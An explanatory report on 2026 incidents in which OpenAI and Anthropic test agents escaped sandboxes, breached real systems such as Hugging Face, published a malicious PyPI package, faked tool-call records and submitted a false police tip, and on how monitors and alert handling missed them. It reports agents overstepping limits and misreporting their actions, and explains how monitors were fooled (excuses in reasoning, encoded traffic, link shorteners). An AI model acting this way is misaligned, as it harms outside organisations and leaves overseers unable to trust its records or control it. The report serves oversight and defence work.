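The response to the Sunday alert took 5.6 hours, which is quick by ordinary standards. In that time, the agents gained more access. At 14:43 they read 956 secrets from a protected store, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. By 16:00 they controlled the machine that ran the package server, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Some of the agents were running a different model and had got in with keys that earlier agents had left behind, so ending a run doesn't necessarily stop later agents from using what it left.

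### Where the four conditions failed

OpenAI had recorded nearly all of the agents' activity. It gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and about 1.2 million message board entries. To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most of the transcripts had small gaps.

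However, agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and the steps for setting up a fake remained visible. The agents said they were trying to fool the test's automatic grader, not a human reader. But the reviewers couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler fakes.

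OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless they are not the logs OpenAI means. A company can avoid relying on these logs alone by keeping a separate record from the machine itself, which an agent would also have to falsify.

People read the records in May, June and early July, but apparently nobody read the test agents' transcripts from 7 July until the alert on 19 July. OpenAI already had AI monitors reading its models' reasoning in most of its internal use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but it wasn't running them on these tests. For those twelve days, the second factor in the formula for P(catch) was close to zero, at least for the transcripts, and more logging would not have raised it.

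In the earlier weeks, the third condition failed. The staff who read the alerts recognised that something was wrong, but each group saw a different and smaller problem. On 27 June, it was a test making noise on the network, and on 5 July, a server with a security hole. To conclude that agents were working together to get out of their sandboxes, someone needed knowledge that was spread over at least two teams and several weeks. The formula treats the reader as one person who either sees the problem or doesn't. In a large company, what one team recognises also has to reach somebody with the authority to stop the work, which didn't happen at OpenAI.

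Journalists blame slightly different failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges that the monitoring was inadequate because it didn't alert the researchers running the test. Axios's description fits the period up to 5 July, when the alerts worked but the follow-up didn't, and Forlini's fits the breach itself. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter public summary says they "should have".

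The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because ExploitGym was an internal test that OpenAI could have stopped and run again the following week. At other companies, whoever is on call will often have a stronger reason to let a coding agent finish, such as when it is halfway through a job that a customer is waiting for.

### Whether OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that its auto-review system, which checks Codex tool calls that need extra permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. Auto-review is Codex's counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode.

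Both claims are retrospective. OpenAI ran its checks on records of an incident it had already investigated, and it calls the auto-review result preliminary.

The claim about reasoning is believable, because these agents were so open that a monitor wouldn't have needed much judgement to see the problem. One of them described its own attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues found that even agents that planned to falsify the record of their actions didn't seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning.

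But OpenAI also used what it learned in the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It doesn't say how much of the result depends on that. A monitor will do well on an incident that helped to shape it, but it could do much worse on the next one, which may look different. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for either system. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

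Replaying old transcripts through auto-review also can't show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked. A live agent may look for another way, as Codex did when Sophos's software stopped its download, so the replay could overstate the benefit of auto-review. It could also understate the benefit, since blocking one early step might have prevented everything that followed.

With so many agents, though, a few actions would probably have got through. Suppose that auto-review blocks 95% of dangerous actions and that its mistakes are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

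1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

The agents shared a message board, so when one found a method that worked, the others could quickly use it. But repeated attempts are easier to detect. Even a system that flags only 5% of dangerous actions will almost certainly flag at least one of 100. A large group of agents is therefore hard to contain by blocking individual actions but easy to notice, which helps if someone responds to a flag by stopping the whole group.

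The events of 27 June cast doubt on that last step. A security tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it and correctly identified its source. An earlier alert about the agents' reasoning would have given OpenAI better evidence, since it would have included the agents' plans as well as their network traffic, but someone would still have had to decide whether to interrupt a test.

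### What OpenAI changed

In June, the run continued because no one saw a need to stop it. The most important change is that staff who are paged about the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. That estimate allows the full 30 minutes in which OpenAI aims to notify staff of a monitor's finding, plus all the time staff then have to respond. It also assumes that the alert would have counted as one of the most severe, which isn't certain. The alert concerned unusual requests to an identity system, and one about a port sweep in a research network might rank lower still. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August.

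The rule also makes false alarms disruptive. Suppose a company monitors a million agent runs a month and one harmless run in 10,000 triggers a severe alert. Staff would be paged for 100 false alarms a month, each with a half-hour deadline and ending in a stalled experiment. They could easily start to declare alerts false too quickly, for much the same reason that developers approve prompts without reading them.

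OpenAI now also requires reasoning monitors whenever a model uses tools in training or testing, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the incident. For its strongest models, it requires them for every use with tools. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, tripwires that only an intruder would touch, and automatic probes that check whether its alerts still work. Like Datadog's tests of Microsoft's audit log, the probes should catch a monitor that has silently stopped working.

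OpenAI also says it is setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The rule on restarts may matter as much as the one on stopping. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing the flaw it knew about, and the agents found another in less than two days. Someone required to approve the restart might have asked what the agents had been doing with administrator access.

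As of late August, OpenAI was still building tools to shut down a whole category of tests at once, and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It had also paused part of the training of its newest models while it worked on security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### A noisy intrusion without the usual safeguards

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, so it had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. The model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype, trained to be persistent and never meant for release. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, giving the models the software and instructions from its public products cut their tendency to break into systems outside the task more than 100-fold. This is another preliminary result from the company itself, but some reduction is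 plausible. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent will do something similar.

We also learn little from the incident about agents that intend sabotage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline and believes the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, not to leave a hidden weakness in Hugging Face's systems. An agent trying to do that would have had good reason to avoid attracting attention.

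Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents' traffic had already crashed a server in early July. Side effects exposed OpenAI's agents, as they had the xz backdoor, but the agents' side effects were much cruder. An agent that plants a subtle vulnerability doesn't sweep ports or overload servers, so it would not have set off any of OpenAI's three security alerts.

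The comparison works better for agents that exceed their task. The agents in July used passwords they had found but nobody had told them to use, as the online shop's agent did when it queried the live database. Suppose the shop's database administrator notices a connection from an unfamiliar address, changes the password, asks the developer to be more careful, and closes the ticket. The database is now safe, as OpenAI's package server was on 6 July, but nobody has read the agent's transcript to find out what else it did that day. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts.

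## Anthropic's searches of stored transcripts for missed incidents

Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of the tests it runs on its models. By July 2026, those transcripts contained evidence that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, but nobody at the company knew. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

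On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for agents that had reached the internet from tests meant to be sealed off from it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and that staff had found three incidents by 24 July. The earliest was from April, so the evidence of it had been in storage for about three months, but staff found it within a day once they knew what to look for.

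Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month hadn't detected the intrusion either.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, the company relied on an AI agent for this search, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They scanned the missing runs and found a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported on 9 September.

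A company's choice of which records to search can rest on the same mistaken beliefs that hid the problem. Anthropic wrongly believed that its tests were sealed, and then misidentified which ones weren't. Only an outside review that needed the same files exposed the second mistake.

### What the agents had done

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic blames the misconfiguration on a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't limit where the agents could look.

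- Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a made-up company's chat application. When it failed, it found a real company online with almost the same name and attacked that instead, in four separate runs. It took login credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that told a made-up company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's live database.
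- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched the internet for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system, downloaded files and left a remote-control script there. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information.

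PyPI was the only organisation that reacted quickly. Its security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, though they had no way to detect that it came from a test at an AI company. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them.

### Scanning 481 million transcripts in two stages

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched much more widely. It gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, from training, and from subagents, which are agents that other agents start. The search had two stages:

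1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
2. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million for incidents.

People couldn't have done the second stage. At five minutes per transcript, it would have taken more than 400 years of full-time work.

The first stage can only find activity that leaves a recognisable address in the transcript. A script that contacts an outside server and prints only "ok" might leave none. An agent can also encode what it sends, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A scan for internet access also isn't designed to find damage inside the company's own network.

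In the second stage, the reviewer has to distinguish attacks on real systems from attacks on practice targets, which can look almost the same. The cases it is looking for are also very rare. The four incidents consisted of only seven runs, but if Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, it would have raised about 9,200 false alarms. People who check the flags can also make mistakes. In a separate review of training tasks, Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

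The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that misses half of all serious incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it ran the scan, and it doesn't report a miss rate for either stage.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

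On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The agents had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and in their reasoning they often described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the agents had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were fake.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It had since run experiments on three of the transcripts, and the results for Mythos 5 were the most worrying.

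Researchers showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the agent had clearly treated about 1% of them that way in its reasoning, and it explained away evidence that the model could recognise outside the task.

The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. If belief in a simulation had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

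The belief did affect the model's behaviour, though. When the researchers added a line stating that the server was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original upload, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to put the package. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, and 40% of the time when it had read the reminder three turns earlier.

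Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The model did admit possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer, but its answers also changed with the wording of the question. Tools for examining the model's internal state gave only weak signs of unexpressed doubts.

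Opus 4.7 gave a different excuse, usually claiming that it had permission to attack. When researchers interrupted the transcript to question it, 75% of its answers claimed this permission and 89% described the target as a real company. When asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none. The attacks stopped completely when researchers inserted a user message clearly stating that access was forbidden.

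The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, also looks less impressive now. In reruns from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The transcript accurately records what the agent did in that run but is a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

Anthropic had the same transcripts in July and September. They were enough to establish within days what the agents had done, but Anthropic spent weeks on experiments to find out why and still has no firm answer. A company that uses a vendor's agent could run some of these experiments itself by editing a transcript and rerunning the model, but it normally couldn't examine the model's internal state.

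Outsiders can check part of the analysis because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can talk to staff, who may share confidential information. With the additional transcripts, METR could test how well Anthropic searched for incidents, as well as how it interpreted the ones it found.

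### A monitor persuaded by the agent's excuse

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents:

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block hacking by customers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
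| Offline monitor | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Caught, after the agent mentioned the harm |

Anthropic built the live monitor after the July discoveries. It looks for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access, and when it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it catches these behaviours "reliably" but gives no miss rate or false-positive rate. These behaviours are also fairly easy to detect, because any internet connection is suspicious in a test that shouldn't have one, whatever the agent's reasons. Most coding agents have legitimate internet access, so a company can't use such a simple rule for them.

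The classifiers that block hacking would have ended all three runs almost immediately, because the prompts described a hacking exercise. They would end nearly every legitimate test for the same reason, and Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations.

Anthropic judged that auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions before they run, would have stopped two of the three attacks. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped targeting the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried simple variations, which auto mode also blocked. In the third attack, the research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. OpenAI's staff had a similar difficulty with the port sweep in June.

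The offline monitor's failure matters most for companies that rely on reading transcripts. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning along with the tool calls, and in the Mythos 5 transcript it accepted the agent's claim that everything was a simulation and therefore harmless. Anthropic's staff had accepted much the same claim in July. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the prompts, tool calls and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

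The run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a flag rate of 1% would produce about 19 flags, yet Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The monitor's mistakes weren't independent, because the same excuse covered almost every action. The few flags would also have had to pass a second filter.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from every monitor would make them miss other incidents. In the research model's case, Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the agent hadn't noticed and described the harm itself. OpenAI's agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. A company could run its monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run flags something. This would cost more and raise more false alarms, but an agent's excuse would no longer be enough to clear it. Anthropic says it is working on making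 its offline monitor harder to sway, and in the meantime it runs an extra classifier on its internal use to detect incidents like these.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own simulations give some reason for caution. In software, data and server-management tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The AI system that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it happens in real work.

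### A false homicide tip

The scan of 481 million transcripts had found no further incidents as serious as the four break-ins, but there were less serious ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
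- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, one of those pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page didn't describe anyone.

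The instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but they didn't forbid submitting forms. A monitor that compared the action with these written rules might have allowed it, even though a false witness statement in a murder case is clearly unacceptable. The new live monitor probably wouldn't have helped, because this test was supposed to use the internet.

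Anthropic had a record of the tip in the transcript, and the police had one in the website's tip records, but the notification email went to a spam folder and no one at the department read it. As a result, detectives didn't waste time on the tip, but the police also didn't find out that it was false.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the local television station 6abc. The company had searched transcripts of its cybersecurity tests first and those it considered lower-risk last. This order was reasonable, but it left the case undiscovered for more than two months. Anthropic stopped the test the day it found the tip and told the police on 7 October.

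Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until then. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said it had notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete. It took nine days to notify the police, whereas it had told the victims of the July break-ins within three days of finding them.

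Novaknown, relying on other outlets' reports, says that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them. The August applications came after Anthropic had started searching for unintended actions and while it was tightening its security tests. In a related test, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page.

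*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in Anthropic's internal use. The link-shortening trick would be easy to overlook in an ordinary company's logs. A log that stores only the address an agent requested would contain the short link, not the site it led to, so a search for a forbidden site's name would find nothing.

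Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that it briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task, and it is changing Claude's training to reduce this. It has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This will prevent tests from producing more false tips, but Anthropic's staff and customers still need agents that can use the internet.

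### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Anthropic has published exact dates for only some of the events, so most of the delays are ranges:

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by the early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins found in July | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Break-in by the research model | Probably June | 24 July | 24 to 53 days |
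| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The June date comes from the research model's reasoning, which gives June 2026 as the date shown on the systems around it. The police learned of the false tip after 81 days. For the people whose systems the agents entered, the delay was also slightly longer than the table shows, because Anthropic first had to find and contact them.

These delays are much longer than the 30 days that Claude Code keeps transcripts on a laptop by default. If Anthropic had used the same limit for its tests, it would have deleted the January transcript by early March, the April ones by the end of May and the transcript of the false tip in mid-August. Nobody would have had a reason to save them, because nobody yet knew anything was wrong.

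An ordinary company can copy the two-stage search on a smaller scale. If the online shop discovered that the agent had queried the live database, it could search every stored transcript for that database's address and have a model compare each match with what the developer had asked for. It would probably find most other queries of that kind. For the loosened session check, the shop would have nothing comparable to search for in the first stage.
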